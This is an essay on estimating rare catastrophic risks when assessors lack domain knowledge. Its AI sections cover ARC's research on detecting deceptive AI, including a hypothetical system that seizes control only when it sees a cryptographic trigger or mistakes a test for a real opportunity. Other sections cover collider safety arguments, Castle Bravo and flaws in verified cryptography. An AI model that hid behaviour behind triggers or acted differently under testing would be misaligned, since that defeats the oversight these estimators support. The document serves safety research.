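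A better-informed reader can also use this condition, that the estimator should have whatever information is available to the system or its training process, to judge when to worry. Suppose an engineer has calculated a few hundred values that the estimator treated as coin tosses, and they look like coin tosses to her as well. She has learned more, but has no reason to reject the estimate. She does have a reason if she knows that training rewarded the system for recognising tests and the estimator did not take this into account, because that fact helped shape the weights.

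ARC thinks a risk estimate can be useful without being very precise. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless system would almost never take one by accident, but a system that pretends to be harmless will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it. If the harmless system took catastrophic actions at a rate of 10⁻²⁰ and the deceptive one at a rate of 10⁻⁹, an estimator whose figures were wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still tell them apart.

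### Triggers the assessor cannot produce

That argument assumes that the system's mistakes can occur on the inputs the assessor considers. They can't if the system misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, as in the case described earlier. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, recounts Christiano's version, in which the system seizes control once it sees the two secret primes whose product is RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. The system can recognise them with a single multiplication.

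If the assessor's inputs include random numbers of the right length, the chance of drawing one of the primes is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimator would give a negligible risk for those inputs.

ARC acknowledges that estimates on the testers' inputs will miss cases like this. It proposes understanding the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that whenever the system expects a particular opportunity, the estimate includes that expectation. Matolcsi objects that this seems to restate the older problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a system to reveal what it knows when it may prefer not to. The system forms its expectation while it is planning, and he doesn't see how estimating its behaviour across a range of inputs would reveal that expectation.

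*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, proposes getting the information from the training process. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible study of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide a plan this way, inspecting the finished network would not uncover it. Someone who watched the weights change during training might still be able to record each new piece of structure as it appeared.

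The account uses the example of a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the system learned this during training, the estimator would receive the same fact, even if no human knew it. The assurance counts only if the estimator knows as much chemistry as the system, whereas Christiano had earlier suggested that an assurance from someone who knows little chemistry might be good enough.

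### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's first substantial experiments on this problem did not address what a system knows. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they asked how often a model would choose a particular *token*, a word or piece of a word, as the next one.

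To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of about 65,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce one of these tokens within that budget.

Two of the methods used *importance sampling*. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, sampled those inputs more often, and corrected for the oversampling. One adjusted each position in the input separately, while the other took a random walk through whole inputs. A third method split the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, presumed the parts were independent, and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The last method fitted a bell curve to how far the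 target token fell short of being chosen.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the true probability, with lower scores being better. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitted bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
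| Presumed independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The independence method did better than the constant answer, which stands in for ordinary sampling, but worse on average than both kinds of importance sampling in all three models. With many more runs, its score improved but levelled off short of the importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was limiting the method's accuracy. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, particularly at the extremes, which is where rare outputs come from.

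They remained interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the bad output, which is infeasible for some systems. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, it is infeasible to find an input that gives one chosen hash. But anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate the probability of the chosen one at 2⁻²⁵⁶.

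The 2024 ranking also depended on knowing the true probabilities, which a real assessor would not. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the tests with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. The independence method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

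Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. At each stage, it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token and generates variations on them for the next stage. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept. If half were kept at each of thirty stages, the estimate would be about one in a billion. The method does not assume that the stages are independent, because each fraction is conditional on the earlier stages, but it does assume a particular distribution of internal states. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model. The independence method did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

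The independence method has tended to overestimate, but only in tests on very small models. A safety assessor might prefer it for that tendency, since a low estimate is usually more dangerous than a high one. However, ARC's two-layer example shows that presuming independence can also make a risk look far too low, and an engineer who knows of a common cause in her system should expect that kind of error.

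### Competing with sampling

Since these experiments, ARC has concentrated on a more basic goal, which it set out in 2025 in *Competing with sampling*. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any type of network with random weights and any desired precision, some *mechanistic* method can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as efficiently as running it on random inputs. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but according to the 2026 account, the rough idea is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

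The account illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, for a total of +40. A sampler assumes that the rest are similar and estimates the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the unexamined numbers balance out, so divides the 40 by 2³⁰, which gives almost exactly zero. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better. If the unexamined numbers did not balance out, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate, and someone would have to supply an argument explaining why they didn't.

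This approach is attractive for AI systems because sampling assumes that a system will behave after testing as it did during testing. A deceptive system violates that assumption, even if it has been tested a thousand times.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieved the goal for one simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, in which each layer combines the outputs of the one before. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out the averages, spreads and higher-order statistics of each layer in turn. ARC explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method never runs the network, yet its estimates for wide networks are more accurate than those from sampling, in theory and in practice. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC also reports methods that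 are competitive with sampling for several other random problems, including counting the variable settings that satisfy a random logical formula.

These are advances on the position in 2024, but nearly all of them concern objects drawn at random, for which the presumption of independence is most likely to work. ARC has made some progress on trained networks with two layers, and it says its methods must handle trained networks in general to be useful. One idea is to find a more structured way of generating random weights, so that the trained network looks like a typical result. The paper on random networks also conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if the method is given the history of the training or selection process. If this is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the programs'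 strategies, without having them play.

Matching sampling is also a weak standard for very rare events. *AlgZoo* explains that ARC usually measures squared error. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling with n runs has an average squared error of about 10⁻⁹/n, so it needs more than a billion runs to do better. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes this point with a combination lock, for which a guess of zero is very accurate and requires no work. A method could therefore beat sampling without distinguishing a system that fails once in a billion uses from one that never fails. Wu and Hilton's scoring by ratios is a better test for safety.

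### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had come to doubt its programme. One of his objections is that a system's risk can depend on facts that aren't in the network. Suppose analysis shows that a system will behave catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears twice in a sample of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Studying the network alone can't show how correlated the properties are, because that depends on the people who write the prompts.

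ARC replied that the estimator needs information about the correlation only if the network has that information. Matolcsi accepts this as a standard for catching a system that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, but points out that it drops the aim of predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a system usually has no information about how often an odd prompt will trigger it. The standard would therefore be of little help to an operator who wants to know how often her controller will fail by accident. The 2026 account adds that one can safely learn about the world from samples, because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas a trained network might have been. This answers the worry about deception, but somebody still has to collect enough samples to detect the correlation.

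Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can estimate the probabilities that matter. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it will write at least a hundred words ending with a threat to kill the user. He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending. ARC usually answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the system's own knowledge. Matolcsi says that after a year of trying, he still could not explain what this meant for a system that isn't explicitly thinking about the probability.

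ARC also hopes to use the estimates in training, adjusting a system until its estimated risk is low. Matolcsi warns that the training could then exploit the estimator's errors. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidate systems are dangerous, and the estimator gives a low estimate to all ten safe ones and to 1% of the dangerous ones. If training only tried candidates until one got a low estimate, that one would be dangerous about half the time. Real training adjusts each candidate in whatever direction lowers the estimate, so it would probably find the errors more often. A low estimate is therefore better evidence of safety when the system wasn't trained to get one.

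Several of these objections depend on which facts an explanation may take for granted. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the model explains that further. But if analysts may also assume that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, they have assumed what they set out to test. In 2025, ARC had no clear rule for telling acceptable assumptions from unacceptable ones, and one of its researchers conceded that any realistic use of the methods would face this problem.

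In 2026, an ARC researcher gave a bolder answer, saying that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens within a purely computational system, and to take facts for granted only when they describe data from an unknown source. For instance, ARC should be able to calculate, more accurately than by playing out the games, how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. The facts taken for granted should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the good behaviour should be explained using simpler facts.

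This would answer the objection if it worked, but ARC has not demonstrated it on a network of any complexity. According to the 2026 account, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of identifying a network's structure and feeding it to an estimator, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Matolcsi reports that his colleagues usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. The newer claims are at least easier to test, because a chess program and the rules of chess are completely known and anyone can check an estimate by playing the games.

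## Unnamed hazards and the chance that the argument is wrong

Chess has a complete set of rules, but the assessor of a real plant can divide his probability only among the possibilities he has thought of. The water-plant assessor who lacked the concept of a common cause had only two entries on his list for the year: no serious failure, with a probability of 0.999, and separate breakdowns of both pumps, with 0.001. When the operator explains that a single power fault can stop both pumps, the assessor has to add an entry and decide how much probability to move to it.

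### Keeping the old odds

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay as they were. If A and B are two incompatible entries on the old list, and P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after the list grows, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Ordinary learning rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This rule adds a possibility and scales down the probabilities of the old ones by a common factor, which explains its name. The table shows two ways the assessor could follow it.

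| Outcome for the year | Before | If he gives the new outcome 0.05 | If he gives it 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious failure | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.9985 |
| Separate breakdowns | 0.001 | 0.00095 | just under 0.001 |
| One fault stops both pumps | not listed | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Odds of the first outcome against the second | 999 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 999 to 1 |

The odds between the two old outcomes stay the same, but the probability of a year without serious failure falls. The rule covers only the outcomes on the old list and doesn't set the probability of the new entry, so it doesn't determine how large the fall is. If the new entry has a probability of 0.05, the odds against a serious failure of any kind drop from 999:1 to about 19:1.

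An operator who knows of the hazard can therefore use the assessor's comparisons but not his total. If his file shows that one make of pump breaks down half as often as another, she can still rely on that when she buys a replacement. She can't use the cell bound for the total, because he never gave her cell a probability.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even the comparisons may have to change. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests something you had never considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

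The same can happen at the plant. Suppose the assessor read about several towns where both pumps stopped on the same day, and concluded that such pumps are unreliable. Once he learns about shared power lines, he has a better explanation for those stoppages, so his odds against separate breakdowns should rise above 999 to 1.

A defender of the rule can reply that the list first grew, with the old odds intact, and the assessor then learned something from his old evidence. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing new happens to prompt the second step. They accept, though, that the old odds should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two stages like the defender, but he argues that philosophers need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes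 before they can define a rule for extending beliefs to it.

An assessor who knows that he may have missed something could reserve some probability for it. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled beliefs about the likelihood of discovering unknown consequences. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers someone who samples objects one at a time and may meet a new kind, as a regulator reading incident reports might. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "something else" is a well-defined possibility for a person who can't describe what it includes. However, they mention one proposal that doesn't require a description and instead bases the probability on how often the person has missed things in the past.

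### Two ways for a catastrophe to happen

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply a similar idea to whole arguments. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

This is the law of total probability with just two cells. Suppose the experts arrive at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have a probability of only 1 in 1,000. The total is

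10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would turn out to have been flawed 999 times in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

The correction barely changes the estimate for ordinary risks, but for tiny ones it makes up almost all of the total. The last row is realistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider. For a reader who allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, that figure is no more reassuring than one in a billion.

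### Setting the last two numbers

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. One statistical model suggests that if all journals checked papers as closely as the leading ones do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws is probably higher, though it may differ between fields.

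They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. Calculations can fail through simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A model can omit something its makers could have included, as the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test found in 1954. A theory can lack a necessary concept. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody knew then that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake.

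The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea of it. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but it gives the reader little evidence either way, so a sensible starting point is the risk she would have assigned without it.

Critics can fairly call such numbers arbitrary, and the total depends heavily on them. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the worked example falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹. If both unknown numbers are 1 in 100, it rises to 10⁻⁴. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that rough and contested probabilities are common in risk management, and unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Leaving out the second term is also a guess, since it amounts to setting the term at zero.

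Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk, which avoids having to start from a guess. If a collider could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Anyone who wants to go ahead has to defend that number. The limit of 1,000 deaths is also open to dispute. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent argued that consistency with radiation policy would require a risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even with no value placed on future generations. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the risk given a flaw would then have to be at most one in a trillion.

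Nearly any alternative to a risk estimate of one in a billion is higher, because there is almost no room below it. This answers the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk. Ord and colleagues address the worry that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they argue, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Even a reader who gives their own argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

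A second argument lowers the total risk far more than a more precise version of the first. Suppose two arguments each put the risk at one in a billion, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a flaw, the total risk is still about 10⁻⁷.

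### The experiment that nature had already run

Particle colliders gave physicists a reason to look for such arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. A third fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything.

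Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause collisions similar to RHIC's. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural collisions destroyed space, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about 2 × 10¹¹/10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

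The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, reaches higher energies, but so do cosmic rays. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions have been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun.

This argument deliberately avoids detailed theory about what a collision might produce or how the product would do harm, because whatever the product is, natural collisions have already produced it many times. The argument can therefore cover hazards that nobody has named, which no list of calculated risks can do. Instead of detailed theory, it depends on two assumptions, both of which turned out to need revision: that the Earth's survival is evidence of safety, and that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters.

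### Survivors as witnesses

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Imagine two universes, each with 1,000 planets like the Earth. All 1,000 last long enough for observers to evolve in the safe universe, but only one does in the dangerous universe. Every observer in either universe finds an intact planet. Among observers, the likelihood ratio of that finding is 1, so it is no evidence of safety. The cases anyone could see depended on the outcome, as with the shuttle flights left off the plot.

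*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that, in general, people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have left no observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas) disputes such claims. The disagreement depends largely on whether one's own existence counts as evidence. If the evidence is that a planet picked in advance survived, it favours the safe universe by 1,000 to 1, because the planet's probability of survival is 1 in the safe universe and 1/1,000 in the dangerous one.

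Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the dispute where they could, by using objects whose loss would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for the collapse of empty space, which nobody would see coming, so there they used the Earth's age. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that all these natural catastrophes together strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report put natural collisions at least 1,000 times more likely than colliders to cause one, so they concluded that the risk from colliders is at most 10⁻¹² a year.

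Over RHIC's planned ten years, this comes to 10⁻¹¹, which is small but more than 10²⁴ times the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ from the simple count. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had run for five years before anyone published the correction.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent identified two problems with the correction. He showed that the Earth's late formation proves nothing about hazards that strike only after a planet has formed, such as asteroids, because a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is then the same whenever it formed. This objection is weaker for the collapse of space, which would also stop planets from forming and was the hazard for which the argument needed the Earth's formation date. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, because on sufficiently pessimistic assumptions the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only 10, and nobody had shown that the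 chance of those assumptions being true was small compared with 10⁻¹².

### Products that move slowly

The second omitted fact is that colliders can create slower particles than cosmic rays do. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a new particle may be slow enough for the Earth to capture it. Even if the Earth has survived many fast black holes, a slow one could still endanger it.

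The same gap had already appeared with strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues relied partly on the survival of the Moon, which iron nuclei have struck about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of an older accelerator. Another group then imagined strangelets that form only when gold nuclei collide at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. The Moon's survival gives no useful limit on the risk under those assumptions, so the group turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Those collisions would produce slow strangelets that end up inside stars and make them explode. Others replied that a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough to do damage at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues thought these scenarios far-fetched and based their case on theory.

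For black holes, CERN's 2003 safety report had also relied on theory. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes evaporate by emitting radiation, and one small enough to come from the LHC should vanish almost instantly. But nobody has observed this radiation. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN's next report, in 2008, reached the same conclusion but based it almost entirely on an argument from cosmic rays.

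Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, supplied the missing work. They assumed that Hawking was wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would begin with an electric charge, and matter slows charged objects. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV (physicists give particle masses in units of energy), and the Sun would stop heavier ones, so the long lives of the Earth and the Sun do count as evidence against this danger.

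A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity and would pass through both. By a rough estimate, slowing one down takes about 3 million kilometres of matter as dense as the Earth, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. In a *white dwarf*, a burnt-out star that can have the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, the distance is 1.5 kilometres by the same estimate. In a *neutron star*, which is denser still, it is less than a tenth of a millimetre. These stars would stop the fast black holes that cosmic rays make, and the black holes would then consume the stars from within.

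Giddings and Mangano next compared how fast a black hole would grow in a star and in the Earth. The LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances, and the growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. They assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in a star. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the Earth would outlast the Sun. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, dense stars would be destroyed long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies whatever the distance is. In the most extreme theories, no white dwarf with about the Sun's mass could last more than a few thousand years, yet astronomers know of some that are over a billion years old.

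Strong magnetic fields deflect cosmic rays, so the argument needs heavy white dwarfs with weak fields. *The Black Hole Case* says that it rests on eight particular stars. Giddings and Mangano mention that another measurement gives one of the eight a lower mass, which would make it less useful. Choosing stars that have survived does not bias the argument, because if the hazard were real, practically no such star would be left to choose. Our own survival does not bias the record either, because the fast neutral black holes would have passed harmlessly through the Earth whether or not they were destroying white dwarfs elsewhere.

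Neutron stars provide a partly separate check. Their magnetic fields shield them from most cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano looked at pairs in which a neutron star orbits an ordinary one. Cosmic rays hitting the ordinary star would make neutral black holes, which the neutron star's field could not deflect. This check is weaker if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei.

### Why ignorance of the details does little harm here

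Giddings and Mangano's argument depends little on what happens inside a microscopic black hole, which nobody knows. To grow dangerous, the black hole has to attract matter from distances much larger than itself, where only its pull matters and the physics is well tested. A theorist with a new account of the interior would therefore have little reason to revise their conclusion, but someone who knew of another difference between cosmic-ray collisions and the LHC's would have good reason to, as the difference in speed had already shown.

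A flaw in the first argument also tends to strengthen the second, whereas in the earlier arithmetic a shared flaw raised the risk. Hawking's evaporation and the process by which a black hole loses its charge rest on similar quantum principles. If those principles were wrong in a way that allowed stable black holes, the black holes would probably stay charged as well, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them long ago. A disaster would require stable black holes that still lose their charge, and also some mistake about the dense stars.

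Ord and colleagues agreed that the layers make the case much stronger, but they still did not want the 2008 safety report to settle the matter. The history of such arguments supports them on how often flaws occur. Besides the error about survival, the first version of the RHIC report described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a claim withdrawn after criticism from Kent. That record makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic. But none of the flaws exposed an actual hazard, which is some reason to keep a low estimate of the risk when an argument is flawed.

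Few other technologies have a natural record of this kind. Newly trained AI systems do not occur in nature, so their assessors cannot use billions of years of natural events as evidence against hazards they failed to list.

Even for colliders, the record has to be matched to each new machine. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and added natural sources of black holes that earlier work had not considered. They could rule out stable charged black holes, but neutral ones again required a separate argument based on stars.

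## Cases in which missing domain knowledge hid the hazard

In the cases below, the assessors lacked or left out the fact that would have revealed a real danger, whereas none of the mistakes in the collider arguments concealed one. The cases can show which assumption was false and who was in a position to notice. They are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such assurances fail, just as the Challenger plot could not show how often launches damaged the seals.

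### The fuel that was supposed to do nothing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Bravo made its tritium during the explosion, when neutrons struck the lithium in its fuel. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of that lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would break up into tritium and helium. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to stay inert. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium as well. This reaction needs fast neutrons, which a hydrogen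 bomb produces in enormous numbers.

At least one of the scientists had allowed for a larger explosion. The website Sonicbomb reports that J. Carson Mark, who led theoretical design at Los Alamos, thought the yield might be as much as 20% above the calculated 6 megatons. That would be 7.2 megatons, less than half the actual yield. A margin of that size can cover errors in the quantities used in the calculation, but the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction. In effect, the designers had given that reaction a probability of zero. A physicist who knew about it would have had to redo the calculation. She could not have corrected their prediction by conditional probability, because they had no figure for a bomb in which lithium-7 reacts.

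The designers were relying on a similar reaction in lithium-6, so they already had the concept, and a laboratory could have measured what fast neutrons do to lithium-7. Ord and colleagues therefore treat the mistake as an omission from the model, unlike Kelvin's, which came from a gap in the physics of his day.

An assessor who wanted to avoid underestimating the yield could have counted all the lithium as active fuel, without knowing how lithium-7 behaves. If 40% of the lithium gives 6 megatons, then by simple proportion all of it gives 6/0.4 = 15 megatons. This matches the actual yield exactly only by luck, because the fuel never burns completely and such bombs also get a lot of energy from uranium.

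In *Castle Bravo*, an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report that radioactive fallout from the test reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 residents. They also examine the winds and the fallout predictions, including one that scaled up measurements from a far smaller test. Even a correct yield prediction might not have been enough to protect the islanders.

### A proof about the wrong part of Wi-Fi

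WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms that each device is talking to the right partner. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic.

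The proof covered the messages but not the moment when a device installs the key and begins to use it. An attacker who interfered with the handshake could make a device install the same key twice. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key, and the repetition weakened the encryption.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack did not contradict the theorem, because the attacker never learned the key and both devices had correctly identified each other. The proof established those two properties, but a reader who concluded from it that Wi-Fi traffic was private was assuming a third that it didn't cover. An engineer who knew about key installation could accept the whole proof and still doubt that the traffic was safe.

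Every programmer who implemented WPA2 had to write the code that installs the key, so this step was widely known. Cryptographers knew that such a counter must not repeat. As with the two pumps connected at random to lines A and B, neither fact was alarming without the other. In 2020 another group published a proof for the repaired protocol, using a model that includes key installation.

### Errors in verified libraries

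Programmers usually rely on shared libraries for cryptography. Some of these libraries come with computer-checked proofs that the code does what its specification requires. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two such libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of those nine caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal.

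The other four errors were in the verified specifications or the proofs themselves. Kobeissi found a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof for one algorithm. The fourth error was a wrong specification for another algorithm, and it undermined proofs that depended on it.

A user can guard against the first kind of error by finding out which parts of the code the makers have verified. Kobeissi uses the term *verification boundary* for the line between verified code and code that is only trusted. The maintainers knew where that line was, but a user who had heard only that the library was "formally verified" might not.

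That remedy doesn't work for a wrong specification, because the specification determines what counts as correct. If it contains the wrong constant, a proof checker will accept code that uses it. In terms of the earlier argument about over-approximation, the analysts defined the set of bad outcomes incorrectly, so a sound proof could still allow a bad outcome. Cryptographic standards are public, so a specialist could have compared the specification with them line by line, but the checker had access to the standard only through what people had written.

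Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company that maintains libcrux, published the statement *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi submitted the first version of his paper. Bhargavan did not mention the paper. He wrote that verified libraries still contain bugs, but that over the past decade these had repeatedly turned up in unverified components while large verified ones stayed free of them. He described two recent bugs in libcrux, both in unverified code, and said that nobody had so far found any in its verified code. He added that the library was still in pre-release and that its documentation set out what was proved for each part. In his expanded paper, last revised in June, Kobeissi disputes the claim about verified code and describes four errors in that code. Bhargavan's statement does not address them.

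Bhargavan had introduced one of the two bugs himself, in fallback code that never ran on the modern machines he used for testing. His tests gave users with different hardware no assurance about that code, however many passed.

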